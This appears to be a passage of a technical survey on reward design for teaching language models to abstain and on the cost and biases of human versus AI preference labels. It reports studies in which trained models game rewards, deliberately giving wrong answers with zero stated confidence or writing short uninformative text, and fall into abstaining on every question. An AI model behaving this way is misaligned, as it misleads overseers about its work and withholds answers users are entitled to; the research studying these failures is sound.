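Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If everything except a correct answer gets a reward of −1, both get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If the other answer were correct instead, the abstention would score below average and become less likely.

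The team trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results for the larger model, Llama 3.1, when it could read retrieved documents. The net score is again correct answers minus wrong ones.

| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
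| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% | −6.6 |
| Reward for correctness only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

Rewarding only correctness produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by about two-thirds from their starting level. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained only for correctness nearly always guessed.

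When the models had no documents to read, the three-way reward lowered accuracy from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for the smaller model, Qwen 2.5. RLHF lowered Llama's accuracy much more, to 20.7%, and raised its wrong answers from 53.1% to 57.8%. RLHF changed Qwen's results little, so this comparison doesn't show what RLHF does in general.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving −0.5 or +0.5 points for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 25% or 75% confidence, respectively. On CRAG, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions when trained with −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with +0.5. They concluded that 0 was best because it gave the highest net score, but that score weights errors and correct answers equally. If errors were weighted three times as heavily, the model trained with +0.5 would score about 3, compared with −2 for the one trained with 0. A developer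 who expects errors to harm users more should therefore reward abstention more.

### When abstention takes over

The three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain on everything. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the abstention trap and traces it to how GRPO compares answers.

Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, giving seven wrong answers and abstaining once. The average reward is −0.875, so the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. Early in training, groups like this one greatly outnumber those that contain both an abstention and a correct answer. Training therefore mostly reinforces abstaining, and the model starts abstaining on other questions too. As it abstains more, it produces fewer of the correct answers from which it could learn which questions it can answer. Once it abstains all eight times, every advantage is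 zero and it stops learning from that question.

Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't change the advantages in these groups. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the abstention in this example has an advantage of 2.65 whether it earns 0 points or −0.9. A lower reward makes a difference only in groups where some answers are correct.

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. With the three-way reward, the model's accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried, and at the smallest it soon abstained on every question. Training with the larger batches did not end in total abstention, so the reward does not always cause it.

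Small models can be very sensitive to the exact reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied this reward on multiple-choice medical questions. A 2-billion-parameter model never abstained when the reward was −0.5. It abstained on 7% of questions at −0.25, 78% at 0 and 100% at 0.3. A 4-billion-parameter model, which knew more of the answers, abstained on only 41% at 0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, but a swing from 0% to 100% is too large to be chance.

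Some of this caution is a correct response to the reward. The smaller model got only 47% of the questions right when it had to answer, so if it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it would do best to abstain on everything whenever the reward for abstaining was above about −0.06. But it could distinguish them to some extent, since about 70% of the answers it still gave when the reward was 0 were correct. Continuing to give those answers at a reward of 0.3 would still have scored slightly higher than abstaining on everything.

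RL can also fail to teach a model to abstain at all. On open-ended maths problems, the same small model almost never said "I don't know" before training, so RL had almost no abstentions to reinforce and the rate stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first training it on example answers, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know". After RL it abstained on 39% of the problems, but its accuracy fell from 46% to 35%.

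### Exploring first, then abstaining

Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on the other answers in the group. If at least one is correct, the model evidently can answer the question, so abstentions and wrong answers both receive −1. If none is correct, abstentions receive +1 and wrong answers still receive −1.

Training with this group-based reward alone left the Llama model less accurate than before, so the team split training into two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every response gets 0 and the model isn't pushed toward either, which gives it time to find correct answers. The other half use the group-based reward so that the model keeps abstaining occasionally. In the second stage, every question uses the group-based reward.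 When the team used the plain reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this because there were no abstentions left to reward.

The table compares the methods on NaturalQuestions.

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
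| Correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Correctness only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| Three-way reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL recovers many of the correct answers that the three-way reward suppresses, but it also produces more wrong ones. For Llama, KARL has the higher net score only if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 times the credit for a correct answer. For Qwen, it has the lower net score even when errors and correct answers are weighted equally. Gao and colleagues report a clear win for both models because they use a different reliability score, which is less favorable to abstention. On that score, a model that guesses on every question and gets 37% right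 receives 37, while one that always abstains receives 0.

KARL's reward leads to these extra errors because one lucky guess is enough for a question to count as answerable. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including at least one correct answer. When it does, the reward penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer, even though abstaining is the better choice at 10% confidence under all but the smallest of the penalties discussed so far.

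### Rewards that follow the success rate

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the share of attempts that succeed, which distinguishes one lucky guess from eight correct answers. If p is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts, leaving out abstentions, the reward for abstaining is

1 − 2p

This is the loss that abstaining avoids, (1 − p) × 1, minus the gain it gives up, p × 1.

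| Success rate (p) | Average reward for attempting | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 |

Abstaining still beats attempting only when p is below 0.5, as it did under the fixed reward of 0. The new reward doubles the difference between the two choices without moving the threshold, so the model has a stronger incentive to make the same choice.

Putting this reward directly into GRPO makes the model learn less from rare successes. Suppose a group has one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The success rate, p, is 1 in 6, so the reward for abstaining rises from 0 to 0.67. That raises the average and spread of the group's rewards, which lowers the correct answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54. In the team's test, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the fixed reward. TIAR avoids this by calculating the advantages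 with the fixed reward and then adding 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions only. In the example, the abstentions' advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37 and the correct answer's stays at 2.12.

TIAR's measured benefit over the three-way reward is small. Pan and colleagues tested both on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises or missing information. They scored abstention with F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. TIAR scored higher on 17 of 31 datasets. On six representative datasets, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.1 for Llama, and from a loss of 5.9 to a gain of 1.1 for Qwen3. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, agreed with human annotators about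 82% of the time.

Nobody has compared KARL and TIAR directly. Their gains over the three-way reward can't be compared either, because one team counted correct and wrong answers to answerable questions, while the other mainly measured whether the model abstained on the right questions.

### Checking answers against documents

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, checked responses for contradictions with web sources instead of comparing them with a known answer. They collected web pages relevant to each training prompt, and a language model compared each response with passages from those pages. A response received 1 point if nothing in it contradicted the passages and 0 otherwise.

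"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer. With this reward alone, a model could get the maximum score by abstaining on every question. The drift penalty prevents this by keeping the policy close to the starting model, which usually attempts an answer. The easiest way to increase the reward while staying close to the starting model is to keep the answers that are probably right and replace the others with "I don't know."

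The trained Qwen3-8B model abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which covers facts about less famous people and things, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Of the answers it attempted on PopQA, 22.3% were correct before training and 40.2% afterwards. On GPQA, the share rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Because the model attempted fewer questions, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. When Chen and colleagues instructed it to make its best guess every time, it did as well as before training, so the fall came from abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly.

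The model was still not cautious enough for PopQA. About 60% of the answers it gave there were wrong, so it would have had a better net score if it had abstained on every question.

The same reward works on longer texts. When the model wrote biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When the drift penalty was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers that left little to contradict. The reward also depends on what the search finds, because a false claim still earns the full point if the retrieved documents do not mention it.

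### Rewarding stated confidence

Developers can also have the model answer and state how confident it is, which leaves the user free to decide whether to rely on the answer. Two common penalties for stating the wrong confidence are

Brier score = (c − y)²

log loss = −ln(c) if the answer is right, −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

where c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Statisticians call both proper scoring rules, because the average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and 0.33 if it states 90%.

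But a model can also lower the penalty by changing its answer. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0, the penalty is 0 under either rule, compared with 0.24 for an honest attempt, or 0.67 under log loss. A model avoids a penalty only when it is certain whether its answer is right, and it can be certain on any question by giving an answer it knows is wrong.

A small model rewarded only for calibration can learn to give almost no correct answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model separately on two sets of maths problems and two sets of reading questions. With a reward for correctness, it solved 95.4% of the easiest problems in BigMath, one of the maths sets. With only the Brier score or log loss as its reward, it solved 0.03%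 and 0.01% of them respectively, and its accuracy was close to zero on the other three datasets too. A model trained on such rewards may respond "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the experiment counted as a wrong answer. These rewards come close to producing a model that is always wrong but perfectly calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues had described as a hypothetical case.

Adding 1 point for a correct answer solves the problem. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports its confidence honestly, it then earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. That is never less than the 0 it would get for a deliberate error, and it rises with p. Trained with this combined reward, the model solved 95.3% of the easiest BigMath problems and stated confidence levels that closely matched its accuracy.

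If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest attempt earns p × (2p − 1) on average, where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving up on those questions. Tan and colleagues treat this as cheating the reward, but the three-way reward is designed to set the same threshold. On a set of reading questions, the doubled penalty roughly halved accuracy where the relevant sources were missing, from 21.0% to 9.6%, and reduced it much less where they were present, from 62.7% to 53.0%. On DeepMath, the harder maths set, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, even though the model could solve about half of the easiest problems.

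The balanced version is related to error penalties. A model's answer to a question can be scored at every possible correctness threshold, with the model counted as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. The scores are then averaged, with more weight on low thresholds. Under Tan and colleagues' general formula, one choice of weights makes this average exactly equal to the Brier score plus 1 point for a correct answer. A model trained this way doesn't need to know the user's threshold in advance, because the user can compare its stated confidence with whatever threshold suits the decision.

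### Training a model to follow a threshold

A model that only answers or abstains needs to be told the confidence threshold above which it should answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL can teach a model to follow this threshold. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 factual questions from TriviaQA, with a threshold of 60%, 75% or 90% stated in each prompt. They then tested it on 2,000 new questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%. For a threshold t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer lost t and an abstention earned 0.

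RL made the model much more cautious. Before training, it answered 79.4% of the questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. After the version of training that used all three thresholds for every question, it answered 27.6% and got 22.1% of them wrong. But raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points in a control that stated the same thresholds but always rewarded the model as if the threshold were 75%, so linking the reward to the stated threshold had no visible effect on how the model responded to it.

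One possible reason is that the method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If the model attempts an answer all eight times, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowers every reward by 0.2, and subtracting the group average cancels the change. The threshold directly affects learning only when a group contains both answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains their results, which also varied a lot between training runs. Their training was brief by commercial standards, so a longer run might succeed.

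The team got better results by leaving the original model unchanged and training a copy as a checker, which estimated the chance that a proposed answer was right. The system showed an answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 65%, it answered about 41% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. At 85%, it answered 21% and got 11.3% of those wrong. Both error rates are below the limits the thresholds imply, which are 35% and 15%. Training three versions of the checker took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve RL runs.

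The checker did not transfer well to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. There, 43% of the answers it showed were wrong, and its average score was slightly below zero, the score it would have earned by never answering. Grading errors may account for part of this, since the test accepted only answers that matched a listed form. One person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the test had marked wrong were right.

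### Questions without an answer key

All these rewards need information from outside the model to determine when it should have abstained. Most use known answers. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset's labels to reward abstention on unanswerable questions about dates and events. Chen and colleagues' method needs documents that would show a claim is false.

Many requests to a chatbot have no answer key. A long answer may contain nine sound statements and one doubtful one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes suits open-ended writing poorly. Searching for contradictions can catch some false statements in a long answer, but it can't establish whether someone should leave a job or how to console a friend. On such questions, rewarding "I don't know" could teach the model to withhold useful advice, and there is no agreement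 on which errors to penalize. To train caution on these questions, developers still have to rely on people's judgement of the answers, and people tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

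## What human labels cost, and what happens when an AI gives them instead

When a question has no answer key, a developer can pay people to judge the answers or have a language model judge them. A model's labels are cheaper and quicker to collect, and many teams can't afford anything else. But they contain different mistakes than human labels do.

### What one label costs

A crowdworker's judgement of two ordinary answers costs less than a dollar. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly paid people in the United States $12 an hour to rate pairs of chatbot answers. A written pair took 79 seconds on average, which comes to about 26 cents before the recruitment platform's fees. A spoken pair took 136 seconds, or about 45 cents.

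One person's ratings are not very reliable, however. For written answers, the ICC for a single rater was only 0.24. Broukhim and colleagues estimate that moderate reliability takes three or four raters. Nine raters brought the ICC to 0.74, just below their threshold for good reliability. At the same pay rate, nine ratings cost about $2.37 per pair.

Unusable work adds to the price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that crowdworkers earned about 41 cents per example for deciding whether "they" meant one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers but still had to pay them, so each usable example cost 93 cents. Local students cost 69 cents per example. They were right more often than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English (80.8% against 68.5%), though the student group was so small that the difference could be chance. Careless work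 is harder to spot in preference labelling, where there is often no correct answer to check it against.

Labels that need careful checking cost much more, because they take longer and require better-paid people. In the experiment on misleading programs, students spent about nine minutes on each program. That time would cost $1.80 at $12 an hour and $15 at $100 an hour, an assumed rate for a specialist. Experts can still disagree, as the three psychiatrists did.

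### What a whole dataset costs

Companies usually buy preference labels through vendors. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. Such a contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer should expect to throw away more of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. Larger efforts cost millions. Meta used about three million human comparisons to train its Llama 2 chatbots, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). At 26 cents each, that many labels would cost nearly $800,000 in pay alone.

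Preference data works best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers need new comparisons for each new model. Vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead, and if a team's training system isn't ready when the data arrives, the data may be out of date by the time the team can use it. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used for a final model.

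Little human preference data is public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. Teams that are new to RLHF therefore often skip human labels and use AI feedback or someone else's reward model. Outside researchers also can't check whether the labels behind leading chatbots are better than the public ones.

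### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Some of the labels that developers buy as human may already come from an AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 had seen workers use language models. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed it. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

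All these figures concern written responses, so they can't be used to estimate how many preference labels come from chatbots. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one, which reduces the temptation to use a chatbot. But cheating would be harder to detect, because the researchers who noticed it relied mostly on unusually fast work and the style of the text, and a preference label contains no text. A worker who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict may even look unusually reliable, because other workers who do the same will tend to agree.

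### How AI feedback works

In AI feedback, a language model receives the user's prompt, two answers and a rule, such as "choose the answer that is less likely to cause harm", and must reply with A or B. The developer stores the choice as a preference label and trains a reward model on it as if it had come from a person.

The judge can also provide more than a bare choice. Before it replies, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words. Rescaled so that they sum to one, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The developer can keep the 75% as a soft label and use the loss

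−0.75 × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.25 × log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

where r is the reward model's score. This loss is lowest when A scores about 1.1 points higher, whereas a single hard label for A would keep pushing the scores apart. The soft label looks like the split among annotators that developers rarely get to see, but it measures how sure one model is. A judge can be 75% sure of an answer that 95% of people would prefer, or that only 40% would.

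#### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced this kind of training for chatbots in December 2022 in *Constitutional AI*. The company wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label large numbers of harmful answers. The method had two stages, both based on a short list of written principles that Anthropic called a constitution.

In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticised its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers and a judge model chose between them according to a principle picked at random. This produced about 183,000 preference labels for harmlessness. Anthropic combined them with about 135,000 labels for helpfulness, which still came from people, then trained a reward model on both sets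 and used it for RL.

When the AI judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it gave one response a probability near 100% in almost every comparison. Training on these probabilities as soft labels produced extreme responses, so Anthropic limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 between the two responses, and a 99% label to a gap of 4.6.

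Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. It mainly explains why Claude should behave as it describes, and sets firm rules for only a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including example conversations, responses that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible responses. These rankings serve the same purpose as the AI labels of 2022.

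#### The 2023 comparison

Harrison Lee, Samrat Phatale and colleagues at Google tested whether AI labels could replace human ones altogether in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, published in 2023. They trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 model. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on human labels to the starting model's 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. On prompts that invited harm, people rated 76% of answers harmless after human feedback and 88% after AI feedback.

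The team estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's prices at the time and counted two calls per pair, one for each order of the answers. For the human figure, they multiplied the 304 words in an average example by Google Cloud's rate for human annotation, 11 cents per 50 words. Both prices are now old, and the ratio depends heavily on how developers recruit people. Participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study earned 26 cents per comparison, only about four times the estimated price of an AI label.

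The result shows that models trained on AI labels can satisfy human evaluators about as well as models trained on human labels, but not that AI labels made the answers more accurate. If the AI judge and the human evaluators both like a summary because it sounds thorough, it counts as a success whether or not it is accurate.

### Where AI judges go wrong

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published the best-known measurements of LLM judges' errors in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023). They showed judges the same two answers in both orders and, in a separate test, padded answers by repeating list items in different words.

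| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |

GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude v1 favoured its own by about 25 points. The researchers had too little data to say whether this was a real preference for their own text. The padding test used only 23 answers, and all three judges are long out of date, so the table shows what can go wrong but not how often it does now.

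Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists JudgeBench scores for several models. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it chooses, scored 86.2%. Reasoning helps a judge check a program, and o3-mini got every programming pair right. It got only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs right, because reasoning can't supply a fact that the judge never learned.

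A judge's bias towards answers in a particular position is the easiest problem to deal with. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 30% of pairs and the better answer in the rest. If the developer randomises the order, the better answer will come second in about half of those 30%, so the judge will be wrong in about 15% of all pairs. These random errors weaken the signal but favour no particular kind of answer. The developer can also show the judge each pair in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes. Neither remedy works for a bias towards longer answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

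People have both of these biases too. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, participants rated whichever answer came second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and gave longer answers higher ratings. The study also found that GPT-4o rated written answers about 10 points higher than the original users had, while new human raters gave almost the same average rating as the users. Higher ratings don't affect a comparison if both answers' scores rise by the same amount.

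AI judges may have learned some of their preferences from people. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which answer people would find more helpful and harmless, it did about as well with GPT-4o's labels (65.2%) as with labels from single human annotators (65.5%). They suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit how well it can judge. The similar scores don't prove this, because GPT-4o and the annotators could have made different mistakes.

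### Using people to guide the AI

Human and AI labels can be combined. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, had people verify a small set of preference labels, then used it to guide AI judges in evaluating a much larger set. They started with 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round:

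1. Annotators verified a set of labels. They could use search engines and chatbots, and had to use a search engine for factual claims, but the final decision had to be their own.
2. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the verified ones.
3. They looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt, and the team combined their votes.

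In the second stage, the team processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without checking any by hand. They compared the existing labels with the reward models' predictions and sent many of the pairs where the two disagreed back to the AI judges.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored highest among open reward models on all seven benchmarks the team used. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced no improvement over the starting model, so quantity alone would not have achieved this. The discarded pairs were useful once the team reversed their labels, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

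Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the first round separately. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. They conclude that human curation is crucial. But a second test shows that the help people received mattered at least as much:

| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
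|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and the full checking rules | 3.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on those sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may not be real. People working unaided, as they did for most of the preference data discussed so far, improved the reward model hardly more than the AI judges did. Having someone look things up and take responsibility for the verdict did help, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the person and how much from the chatbot they consulted.

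### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A developer who has a million AI labels and a few thousand human ones could simply train on all of them together, but the AI's biases would swamp the human labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it. Some pairs need both kinds of label. In a simplified form, the training loss is

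corrected loss = L_AI(all AI-labelled pairs) − [L_AI(sample) − L_human(sample)]

Each L is the policy's average DPO loss, calculated with either the AI's labels or the people's. The sample is the set of pairs that have both kinds of label. The part in brackets measures how much the AI's labels distort the loss. If the sampled answers came from a different model, the method also gives more weight to pairs the model being trained would be likely to write.

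The correction is easier to follow with a simpler quantity, the share of pairs in which people prefer the longer answer. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the judge prefers it in 71% and people prefer it in 58%. The judge's estimated bias is 13 points, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected figure of 57% for all the pairs.

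The AI labels are worth having only if the judge usually agrees with people. If the two disagree on 15% of pairs in this example, the corrected figure, which uses only 1,000 human labels, is about as precise as one from 1,800. If they disagree on 25%, it is barely more precise than one from the 1,000 human labels alone. Xia and colleagues prove that closer agreement also reduces the number of human labels needed for training. Agreement can never be perfect, because no judge can predict the random errors in individual human labels.

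To test the method, Xia and colleagues took human preference labels, reversed 40% of them at random to imitate a poor judge, and then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. A summarization model trained on this mixture without the method had a win rate of 65.0% against reference summaries. The method raised this to 78.8%, close to the 80.4% from training on true labels alone.

This experiment tests the method on random reversals, which are easier to correct than bias. Another experiment used a small language model as the biased judge, but a larger model took the place of the human labellers. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when all the labels came from the larger model. The main results also don't include a policy trained only on the human-labelled fifth, which would have shown how much the AI labels added.

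The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. If people prefer a confident false answer that the AI judge correctly rejects, the method treats the difference as the AI's bias and removes it.

### Deciding which labels to buy

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many quick comparisons and a few expensive checks. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of this choice in *Labels or Preferences?*. Two AI models each guess a value, such as how polite a message is. The developer can pay 1 unit to learn which guess is closer to the truth, or a higher price ρ to learn the truth itself, which also reveals the closer guess.

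They prove that the developer can't do without the true values. As the share of items with a known true value shrinks towards zero, the uncertainty of the final estimate grows without limit, provided that the true values contain information the comparisons lack. Comparisons belong in the best mix whenever

ρ > information gained from a true value / information gained from a comparison

Here "information" means how much of the variation left unexplained by the AI guesses can be explained by knowing the true value or the comparison. At the earlier prices of $15 for a specialist's check and 26 cents for a quick comparison, ρ is about 57, so comparisons would be worth buying unless a check was at least 57 times as informative as a comparison.

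Dong and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. It produced narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true values, and the intervals were still about as reliable as intended. But they were estimating statistical relationships, such as the one between hedging words and politeness, not training a chatbot. They also calculated the comparisons from the true values, so the comparisons contained no errors. A real annotator may choose the better-written guess instead of the closer one, which makes comparisons less useful than the formula predicts.

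#### Spending less on clear cases

AI ratings can also help developers decide how many people should rate each pair of answers. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored both answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. The further apart its average scores were, the more the human raters agreed. The correlation was modest for written answers (0.38) and weaker for spoken ones (0.23), but the researchers found the same pattern with models from Google and Alibaba.

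A single rater agreed with the whole panel on the better answer 76% to 78% of the time for the pairs GPT-4o scored furthest apart, but only 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, for the pairs it scored closest together. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters instead of three for pairs of written answers that GPT-4o scores more than 23 points apart, which would save a third of the cost on those pairs. If such pairs made up 40% of a dataset, the total saving would be about 13%.

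This saves money, but the pairs on which people and the AI agree are not necessarily safe to skip, since both might confidently prefer an answer for its length. The study also left out offensive and distressing material, on which the psychiatrists disagreed most.

### Labels from the model's own consistency

Jiaxin Wen, who also led the QuALITY experiment, and a team mainly from Anthropic went further and produced labels without people or a trained judge. They started with pretrained models that had never had RLHF. They reasoned that such a model already has a concept of a helpful answer or a correct solution, and that a good set of labels is one that, taken together, is coherent according to the model.

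Their method searches for labels with a high score on

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that they all follow one idea. The second prevents contradictions such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. Without it, the method could give every item the same label, which would be perfectly predictable and useless.

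The search starts with about eight random labels. It picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, fixes any contradictions and checks the score. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, so that it can recover from early mistakes. It can also revise earlier labels as it adds more.

The table shows how accurate Llama models were after training on labels from different sources.

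| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

For the first two tasks, the reference labels were the benchmarks' correct answers. For the third, one human annotator labelled each pair, and the model's own labels did better than the human ones. The test for that task used the majority vote of four people, so the model's labels were better than one person's at predicting what several people would choose, as we would expect if they removed some of the random error in individual judgements. The result doesn't show that the model's labels measure helpfulness better than people's judgements do.

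The team also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model fitted to the model's own labels for 5,000 pairs and the other with a reward model fitted to Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained with the model's own labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus rather than from people, so any bias it shared with either of the reward models used in training would have gone unnoticed.

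#### What a model cannot tell itself

The method can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and did not tell the model about it, the model's labels were no better than guesses. The method could fail in the same way on a company's own refusal policy or the wishes of a minority of users. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this limit, in which such methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations are already close to the truth about the task.

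A different concept may also be more prominent than the one the developer wants. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several related methods on datasets with such distractions built in. All of them performed worse when a feature unrelated to truth stood out. Some also did worse when one label was much more common than the other, and they were often overconfident about questions of value that have no correct answer. The study concludes that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because they used idealised data. In real use, developers would have no correct labels to reveal such failures.

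### Which errors AI labels remove and which they copy

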